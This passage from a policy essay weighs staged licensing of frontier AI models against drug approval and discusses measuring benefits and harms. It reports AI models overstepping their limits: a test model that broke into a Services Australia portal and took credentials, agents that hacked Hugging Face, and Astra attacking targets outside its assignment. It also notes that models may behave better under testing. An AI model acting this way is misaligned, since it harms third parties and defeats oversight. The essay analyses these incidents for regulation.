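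This calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, and they often won't. The regulator chose hospitals and water companies because they were unlikely to attack anyone, so their clean record is weak evidence of how criminals would use the model. Capped public access gives the first real evidence about misuse, though a patient criminal might wait for general access.

The law sets the stopping rules before each step begins because, once an incident happens, both the developer and the regulator would be tempted to explain it away. The developer would have customers to lose, and the regulator might have to defend its own approval. If the regulator misses a deadline, current users keep their access but the developer cannot add new ones. This rule avoids both the automatic release and the indefinite wait that different bills in Congress would produce.

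If each of the first three permissions runs its full length, the model reaches the general public after 24 weeks, about two-fifths of the life of a model that stays current for 14 months. People on the waiting list lose whatever the model would have done for them, and the organisations that win the lottery gain an advantage over the rest. That advantage may be tolerable among hospitals, but it could be worth a great deal of money among competing banks.

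The benefit test is also limited to software repair. Once access is general, people will use the model for many other things, some of them harmful. The regulator could record those uses during capped access, but it could not run a lottery for each.

### How conditional approval has worked for medicines

Medicine has the longest record of conditional authorisation. Since 1992, the FDA has given accelerated approval to some drugs for serious conditions based on an early measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

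Some patients gain a lot from the earlier access. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

The FDA has converted most of its accelerated approvals to full approval. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 approvals for particular uses up to December 2024, of which 189 had been converted, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open. About four in five of the 234 with an outcome had become full approvals. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* runs to December 2025 but omits vaccines and gene therapies, among other products. It finds 60% confirmed, 26% still in trials and 14% withdrawn.

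The reasons for withdrawal bear on whether to require evidence of benefit. According to Ronnebaum, 8% of all the approvals were withdrawn for lack of clinical benefit, 3% because there was no trial and only 2% over safety concerns. A follow-up that checked only safety would therefore have led to about one in seven of these withdrawals, and the other drugs might have stayed on the market without anyone showing that they helped.

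Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from groups that included insurers, drug companies and patients' organisations, all of whom opposed approving drugs on safety alone. One objection was that companies would then have little reason to produce evidence of benefit after launch. This supports the AI Now Institute's argument that firms study efficacy when the law requires them to.

Full approval does not always mean that patients are better off, though. One-third of the cancer drugs that got accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for delaying tumour growth, and later got full approval, had not shown longer survival or a better quality of life. The FDA also grants some cancer drugs full approval at the outset, based on early measures such as tumour growth. Researchers quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* object that this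 removes the "safety net" of a confirmatory trial.

Companies often finish their trials late. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. That year, Congress let the FDA require trials to be under way at the time of approval, required progress reports every 180 days and sped up withdrawals. Dardouri and DiStefano still found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026 in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was 59 months late. One of the drugs was for a form of lung cancer, with up to 36,500 eligible patients.

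The trials seem to be getting faster. The mean time to full approval fell from 57 months for 1992–2014 to about 38 months for 2015–2025, according to Ronnebaum. Part of this drop may not be real, since the slowest recent trials have not finished and so aren't yet in the average. Companies whose drugs got accelerated approval between 2021 and 2025 expect to complete their trials after about 46 months.

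In the European Union, a conditional marketing authorisation for a drug lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. Before a drug can receive one, the European Medicines Agency must judge that its benefits outweigh its risks and that having it immediately is worth the uncertainty. In a 2017 report on its first ten years with the system, the agency counted 30 such authorisations. Eleven had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The authorities had not revoked any.

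### Permissions that are hard to take back

Withdrawal usually works if the company agrees to it. Manufacturers requested 92% of the withdrawals in Ronnebaum's count, often after pressure from the FDA. Companies have formally contested only three proposals. The FDA needed 11 months to end the approval of Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Even with its stronger powers, it needed seven months to end the approval of Pepaxto, a cancer drug.

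These delays understate the problem because they are counted only from when the FDA proposes a withdrawal. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level, but patients in the trials had less than 1%. The company missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

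Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, shows how patients' hopes can make a permission harder to withdraw. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on a placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA still gave it full approval for children who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. Several patients later died of liver failure. The FDA demanded a halt to shipments, parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency allowed treatment to resume for children who could walk.

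An expiry date is supposed to prevent this by keeping the burden of proof on the company. Europe's experience with Translarna, another Duchenne drug, suggests that such a date helps only if officials are willing to let an authorisation lapse. The EU authorised the drug conditionally in 2014 and kept renewing the authorisation even though trials missed their main goals. The European Medicines Agency recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the European Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025.

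Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the regulator withdraws its approval. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research on drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on sale for another, and whose use fell after a confirmatory trial went badly. Published evidence can therefore have some of the same effect as a withdrawal, at least where buyers are experts who read it. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company is less likely to stop using it because of a disappointing trial.

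Fewer patients volunteer for a drug trial once they can get the drug without the risk of a placebo. A developer would have the same difficulty after general access, because it could no longer find many people without the model to compare with its users. It therefore needs to start the comparison before each expansion of access, as the lottery in the hypothetical case does.

### Staged releases in 2026

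The largest developers staged several releases in 2026 although no law required it. In April, Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could find software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Finding flaws is evidence of efficacy, but to show a benefit, Anthropic would have needed to count how many flaws the firms repaired in time and compare that with how many they would have repaired anyway.

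OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra partly by capability. On 1 September it classed the model as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Two days later, according to the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. If the refusals hold, this approach lets most people use the model early while OpenAI restricts its dangerous capabilities. But a first stage of a few days is too short to show whether the model makes anyone better off.

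The launch page cites achievements such as a score of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. This score shows what the model can do but not how much its users benefit. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. A regulator with a stopping rule would have had to decide whether a simulated attack without safeguards triggered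 the rule.

A developer can also stop a release at the first step. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal article. That was the right kind of decision for a staged system, but OpenAI made it under its own rules and could have released the model anyway.

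### Where staging breaks down

Staged authorisation ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, because no later stage can take them back. Six months without incident on the developer's own servers would not be enough to show that the weights are safe to publish, since that record depends partly on safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove. Before publication, testers would need to retrain the model to remove those safeguards and see what it could then do. *Certified Safe* likewise recommends testing a model with the methods that its future users will have.

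Hosted models are easier to withdraw, but users may come to depend on them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to it, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. A regulator would face more pressure if hospitals had rebuilt their record-keeping around a model. The regulator could require early users to keep a working alternative, and could give them notice of a withdrawal unless the danger was immediate. Keeping an alternative costs money, which reduces the benefit that the trial is meant to measure.

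A new model may also arrive before the previous one finishes its stages. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, when the hypothetical model would still have been available only to vetted users. Evidence gathered on the timetable of a typical recent drug trial would arrive after roughly three generations of models.

Reusing some of the evidence from an earlier version of a model to authorise a new one would save time. *Certified Safe* proposes repeating only a representative sample of tests after a change. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers declare planned changes in advance, with extra checks for any substantial change outside the plan. Reusing evidence works best for small updates. If every version can rely on evidence from the one before, a model could eventually hold a licence based on a trial of a very different model, as has happened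 with medical devices. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a new trial after a set number of versions or whenever a model gains a dangerous ability.

Finally, capping the number of users limits only some kinds of harm. If scams rise with the number of accounts, a cap of 300,000 keeps their number low. But one user is enough to make a biological weapon, and a model that escapes its developer's control can cause harm without outside users, as in the Hugging Face break-in. For these dangers, developers would need strong evidence of safety before they use the model internally, when they have the least experience with it.

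## Can benefits be measured before release?

A regulator can demand proof of benefit before release only if a developer can measure a model's benefits while few people have it. Drug companies can do this for a drug because a trial tests something narrow: whether the drug improves a specific outcome (the endpoint) in patients with a specific disease more than a specific alternative (the comparator) does. For a general-purpose model, someone has to choose the product, the users, the endpoint and the comparator, and each choice can change the result.

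### Product, users and endpoint

A pill has the same composition in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a model's behaviour depends partly on the standing instructions its developer gives it, the tools it can use and how much computation it may spend on an answer. Customers then retrain it on their own data or build it into larger programs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator must decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and which models new evidence applies to. The FDA can pool thousands of patients' records because they all took the same molecule, but reports from a hospital that retrained a model and a bank that didn't may describe two different products.

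Drug companies recruit patients with a diagnosis, but a frontier model's users have nothing so definite in common, and the measured benefit depends heavily on which users are chosen, even among programmers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated how much more code programmers saved after they began using AI agents that work alongside them. The increase was 217% for the least active quarter and 62% for the most active quarter, so a model developer that wanted an impressive percentage would recruit occasional programmers. But the least active quarter gained less than one piece of work a week, from a base of about 0.4, while the most active gained about 13, from a base of about 21.

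A drug trial measures a chosen outcome, called an endpoint, such as pain for a painkiller. For an AI model, the endpoint could be hours saved, mistakes avoided, profit or how much a pupil learns, and a model may improve one of these while making another worse. The FDA bases accelerated approval on surrogate endpoints, which are early measures, such as tumour growth, that stand in for the real outcome. The obvious surrogate for AI is a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of problems. A surrogate is useful only if research has linked it to the real outcome, and for AI that link is weak even in programming, where researchers have unusually good records.

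### The comparator problem

Suppose an insurer's staff settle 10 claims a day without AI, 14 with a developer's previous model, and 15 with either the developer's new model or a rival's model that is already on sale. The developer could truthfully report a gain of 50%, 7% or nothing, depending on which alternative it compares the new model with.

Comparing the new model with no AI shows what AI is worth to the insurer, and comparing it with the previous model shows what the upgrade is worth. For a licensing decision, the most relevant comparison is usually with a rival's model, because the insurer will buy that one if the regulator refuses the licence. But if a new model had to beat the rival's, one that only matched the market leader would fail, and whichever company got its licence first would be protected from competition. A second model of equal quality can still lower prices and give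 customers a backup when the first fails, but counting settled claims measures neither benefit. The FDA often accepts a comparison with a placebo, but an equally lenient rule for AI would credit each new model with gains that earlier models had already delivered.

A stricter comparator also requires a larger trial, because the gain to be detected is smaller. If the number of claims settled a day typically varies by about five between employees, a trial with fewer than 20 people in each group could usually detect a gain of five claims a day. Detecting a gain of one would take about 400 in each group, because the number of people needed rises with the square of the precision required.

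It is hard to keep a comparison group from using any AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that control group participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines increasingly include AI. If a third of the insurer's control group secretly used the rival's model, the group's average would rise from 10 claims to 11.7, and the new model's apparent gain would fall from 5 to 3.3. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each programmer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. That method can measure the effect of AI tools in general, but year-old records can't show whether a new model is better than one released last month.

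Even long records may not show how much each new model contributes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company over 28 months, during which Anthropic released three successive frontier models. The researchers could not tell how much each model had contributed, because staff were using AI more heavily every month anyway. An invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rose sharply among early adopters after the release of Opus 4.5, one of the three models. This suggests that the upgrade mattered, but a regulator still couldn't tell how much of the gain to credit to the model.

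### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell wrote mainly about approving models for safety, but a net-benefit test also needs an estimate of the harms. Drug regulators can make one because they mostly know which harms to look for. For example, they have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how likely it is.

A regulator may be able to identify a possible harm from a frontier AI model but have no basis for estimating its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It may also fail to imagine some harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI models with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests gave false comfort because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testing AI models is also harder because their training may teach them to behave better in a test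 than in ordinary use. If an estimate of harm leaves out the largest harm, subtracting it from even a perfect estimate of benefit gives a meaningless answer.

The harms of an AI model may also spread beyond its users. A dangerous drug mostly injures the people who take it, and one that fails in development usually goes unused. But thieves can copy an unreleased model, and someone in a country with no licensing law can use a model to attack people in a country that has one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement on minimum rules matters far more for AI than for medicines.

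Approval also depends on the regulator being able to see what companies do. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and public registers, so a company can hardly run one in secret. Even so, one study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies that use a model often lack the skills, money and access to test it as thoroughly as its developer could. They think the economics of training help somewhat, because a very large training run requires data centres and electricity that outsiders can detect. This check would weaken if training became cheaper.

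They think the greatest of these obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. They do not think either is necessarily permanent. The American drug law of 1906 only let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Requirements to prove safety and effectiveness came later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could similarly begin with registration and incident reports, learn which harms recur, and develop tests for them before claiming the power to block releases. Countries could also try different rules and copy what works. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA and later moved towards its standards, so looser rules abroad do not always lead to lower standards.

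Carpenter and Ezell concede that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning. That risk is a serious objection to delaying safety tests but a weaker one to delaying benefit tests, because a regulator could license models on safety alone while researchers worked out how to measure the benefits.

### How much of a capability reaches users

Programming is a good field for studying the link between what a model can do and what people gain from it, because programmers' tools record nearly every step of their work. Until early 2026, the standard measure of a model's programming ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. The model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

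OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected repairs that worked. A model that solved all the remaining problems would have scored about 84%, barely above the best score at the time, 80.9%. OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, which would raise their scores.

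Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from an outside research group, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed", so the criticism no longer rests only on OpenAI, which had an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A regulator using either benchmark as a proxy for benefit would have had trouble telling even whether the models had become better programmers.

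Demirer and colleagues measured what happened after programmers started using the tools. They combined Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool with public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The data covered more than 100,000 programmers. The researchers matched each one with a programmer who had been about as active a year earlier, then followed both for 30 weeks. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

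| What the researchers counted | Level with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people hold up the later steps because they still have to review the code, test the program and decide what to launch. In a separate analysis of app stores, they found that new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet new apps received no more ratings in total in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. New Android apps and Chrome extensions brought no rise in total downloads either.

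These data would not justify a developer in claiming a seventeenfold gain, or a critic in claiming no gain at all. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and a person who builds an app for her own use benefits even if nobody else downloads it. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where AI may help most. The programmers chose to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect plans they already had, although the researchers found no sign of a rise before they adopted them.

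He and colleagues looked more closely at one company, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers' average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

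The added work was real in that pull requests became larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. But the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review expanded. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though slower damage could have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

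Other companies may not have had the same decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so an applicant could choose the method that gave the result it wanted.

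### Trials with early users

A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by holding a lottery for early access, like the one among hospitals and water companies in the previous section, so that who gets the model doesn't depend on enthusiasm for it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 rules for such trials. For instance, researchers should freeze the version of the model so that an update halfway through does not change what they are testing. If colleagues are likely to share the model, researchers should randomise whole teams. The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold of statistical significance for new claims, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. By a standard calculation, that requires about 70% more participants, so the insurer's trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to detect a gain of one claim a day.

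Recruitment, eight to twelve weeks of use and the analysis would probably take four or five months in total, so the frozen version might be obsolete before the results came out. Money is less of an obstacle. Paying 1,400 participants $50 an hour for one 40-hour week would cost a developer $2.8 million, or less if their employers let them take part as part of their normal jobs. A frontier developer can afford that, but a university laboratory may not be able to.

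A shorter trial of eight weeks would probably have overstated the benefit in one setting and understated it in another. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alone added 85% to programmers' usual commits in the first ten weeks, but only 34% in weeks 21 to 30. They suspect that people were experimenting at first, or had adopted the tool during a busy spell. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew with experience, from about 51% after three months to 99% after nine.

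A self-interested developer would have other ways to bias the result. It could recruit people who already like AI, compare them with people who have no AI, and count something easy to increase, such as lines of code. It could also measure many outcomes and report only the best. With 20 unrelated outcomes and a 5% chance of a false success on each, a useless model has a 64% chance of at least one false success. The 0.5% threshold cuts that to about 10%. Registering the comparison group, outcomes and analysis before the trial would prevent much of this, provided the regulator also learned of trials the developer abandoned.

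*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot laboratory study with volunteers and concludes that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of formally testing whether it helps. It reasons that regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer from these studies. A release licence would create that need. Descriptive studies could still come first, because a regulator that has watched nurses use a model is better placed to choose what a formal test should measure.

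### Sector claims and forecasts

A developer could claim a benefit in one sector, for example that its model cuts the time nurses spend on discharge letters by 20% without adding errors. Hospitals already record much of the data a researcher would need, so testing this claim might take two or three months once a hospital had agreed to a trial. Testing a claim that patients live longer could take years. Testing ten sectors at once would not necessarily take longer than testing one, but it could cost about ten times as much, since each sector needs its own partners and outcome measures.

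The developer would naturally choose the sector where its model does best, and perhaps a hospital whose existing system is unusually slow. A regulator could choose the sectors itself or select the hospitals by lottery. Even an unbiased result would show only that the model helps with discharge letters.

Forecasts would take the least time before release, perhaps a few days, and might cost little to write. The developer would register a prediction of who will use the model, for what and with what effect, and somebody would check it later. The developer might predict that 30% of use will be programming, and that after six months the organisations using the model will fix 20% more faults than those on a waiting list. Checking the forecast would need much the same data as a trial.

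Forecasters reward honesty by asking for a probability and scoring it with a penalty equal to the square of the error. Suppose the developer privately thinks the 20% gain has a 60% chance of happening. If it says 60%, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it says 90%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. Honesty minimises the penalty, but the developer will accept a bad score if an optimistic forecast wins a licence worth billions of dollars. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be very large or count against the developer's next application.

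The developer could also predict something trivial, or influence the outcome by offering programmers a discount. Even an accurate forecast can fail to show a benefit. Correctly predicting the rise in commits, for example, would not have shown whether anyone used the resulting apps. A registered forecast therefore cannot by itself meet a burden of proof before release. It is most useful as a supplement to a trial, because it commits the developer in advance to a measure by which others can judge the model.

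### Licences for named uses

Supporters of proof before release can reply that a developer could name a few uses, prove a benefit in each and get a licence for those, without measuring everything. Regulators already assess AI products this way. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Most were approved because they resembled an earlier device, so the figure does not represent 800 trials of benefit, but it does show that an agency can assess AI products with a stated purpose.

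The reply is right about what a developer can prove, but it is hard to decide what the licence should then allow. Suppose a trial shows that a model would save hospital clerks $50 million a year, and hospital paperwork turns out to be 2% of the model's use. The other 98% could bring a gain of $1 billion or a loss of $200 million, and the trial would not show which. The regulator would therefore still not know the model's net benefit.

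If the licence covered only the named uses, the developer would have to make the model refuse everything else. That is feasible for a specialised program but much harder for a chatbot, because the same request can serve different purposes. A clerk may ask for a summary of a medical record to write a discharge letter, while an insurer may ask for the same summary to find a reason to reject a claim. Strict limits would also stop users from discovering new uses. If the model's weights were published, nobody could enforce the limits.

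The regulator could instead treat one proven use as enough for general release, as happens with medicines. But the doctors who prescribe a drug for unproven uses have years of training, and patients can sue them for malpractice. Carpenter and Ezell observe that comparable professions and legal checks are only beginning to develop for AI. Without them, a developer could prove the model's benefit for whichever use was cheapest to test and then sell it for every other purpose.

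A regulator could also test the underlying model for safety and require proof of benefit only from finished products, such as the discharge-letter program, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes. But if the same model were also available as a general chatbot, the clerk could paste the record into that instead. The hospital program's developer would have to pay for a trial and compete with a cheaper product that nobody had tested for the same job, so developers would have a reason to sell the general version and claim no particular use for it.

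## Can harms and benefits be measured after release in time to act?

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, describes a problem with waiting for evidence from actual use. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead, which oil companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run better. By the time governments decided to remove it half a century later, manufacturers had designed refineries and cars around it, and the United States did not complete its ban for road vehicles until 1996.

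The Collingridge dilemma is a problem for both sides. If nobody can foresee a model's effects, tests before release will miss many of them, and if nobody can change an established technology, evidence from use may come too late. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. For an AI model, that means somebody has to notice a harm, establish that the model caused it, weigh it against the model's benefits and still be able to withdraw the model.

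### 84 days to report a breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It asked the model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, which the model should have answered from published statistics. Instead, the model got into non-public parts of a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen anyone's medical records.

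The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The count starts on 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, although it was already early 19 June in eastern Australia.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
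| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
| 23 September | Albanese speaks about it publicly in New York | 97 |

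Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. It found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs, and it began that review only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Without that second incident, the first might have stayed hidden for much longer. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

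OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency, which it did by emailing a public inbox for security tips. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. On 15 September the agency rated the incident as low in impact. An official who relied on the email would have underestimated the breach.

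The intrusion seems to have done little damage, but anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it for 89 days. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is roughly right, 84 days is far too long to wait for a warning.

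OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better, but it had no legal duty to report sooner. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victims, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to. In November, the government promised such a law and an AI safety regulator, in legislation it plans to introduce in 2027 (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

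Detection was much faster in the attack on Hugging Face, because the company itself noticed. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security test had taken part.

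Both breaches happened during testing. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* describes them as part of a series of incidents in which models left their test environments. Assessing models after release would have been too late to catch the breaches, and so would requiring a licence for public release. Catching them would have required a rule covering training and internal use, and somebody watching what the models were doing at the time.

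Whoever monitors a model after release would also need to look beyond its final answers. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine how agents carry out a task as well as whether they succeed. The model could have received full marks on a test that scored only its answer about skin medicines.

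### Whether AI is costing young workers jobs

Unlike breaches, social harms usually leave no records that investigators can trace to a particular model, and their cause can remain unclear for years. For example, entry-level hiring has fallen by 14% to 29% in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, according to Fortune (2026). Economists have several years of data but still disagree about whether AI is responsible.

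In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups according to how far language models could take over or speed up the work. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

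Several details point towards AI. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so the occupations are not simply declining. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The losses are largest in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's model Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap also persists when the researchers leave out technology firms, whose hiring had boomed during the pandemic.

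Brynjolfsson and his colleagues nevertheless say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and when they adjust for education, their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18% to 9%. This might mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has harmed graduates. It might also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

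The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a large government survey. The plausible range for the survey estimate runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a small difference in the other direction. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than typical American firms.

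Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think economists may be blaming AI for the effects of remote work. Beginners are harder to train and supervise when they work from home, so firms may prefer experienced workers. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones a language model can help with. Across occupations, exposure to remote work and exposure to language models have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

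Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the same four countries for 2017 to 2025. They compared occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with those one standard deviation below. When they considered AI alone, the share of new hires going to junior workers in the more exposed occupations fell by around 5 percentage points by 2025. The result was about the same when they considered remote work alone. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

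Lambert and Schindler also looked at what employers did, and found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired proportionately fewer juniors in 2023 to 2025 than otherwise similar firms. This is stronger evidence than exposure alone, though firms that chose remote work may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. Lambert and Schindler studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring, so they do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

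Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated the comparison as closely as they could with their payroll data. After they accounted for remote work, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online career profiles and advertisements. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the position and the worker's history.

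The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring does not settle whether AI caused it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that part of the early fall in their data only reversed a pandemic boom. By November 2022, occupations exposed to AI were roughly back to their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen about 17 percentage points below it.

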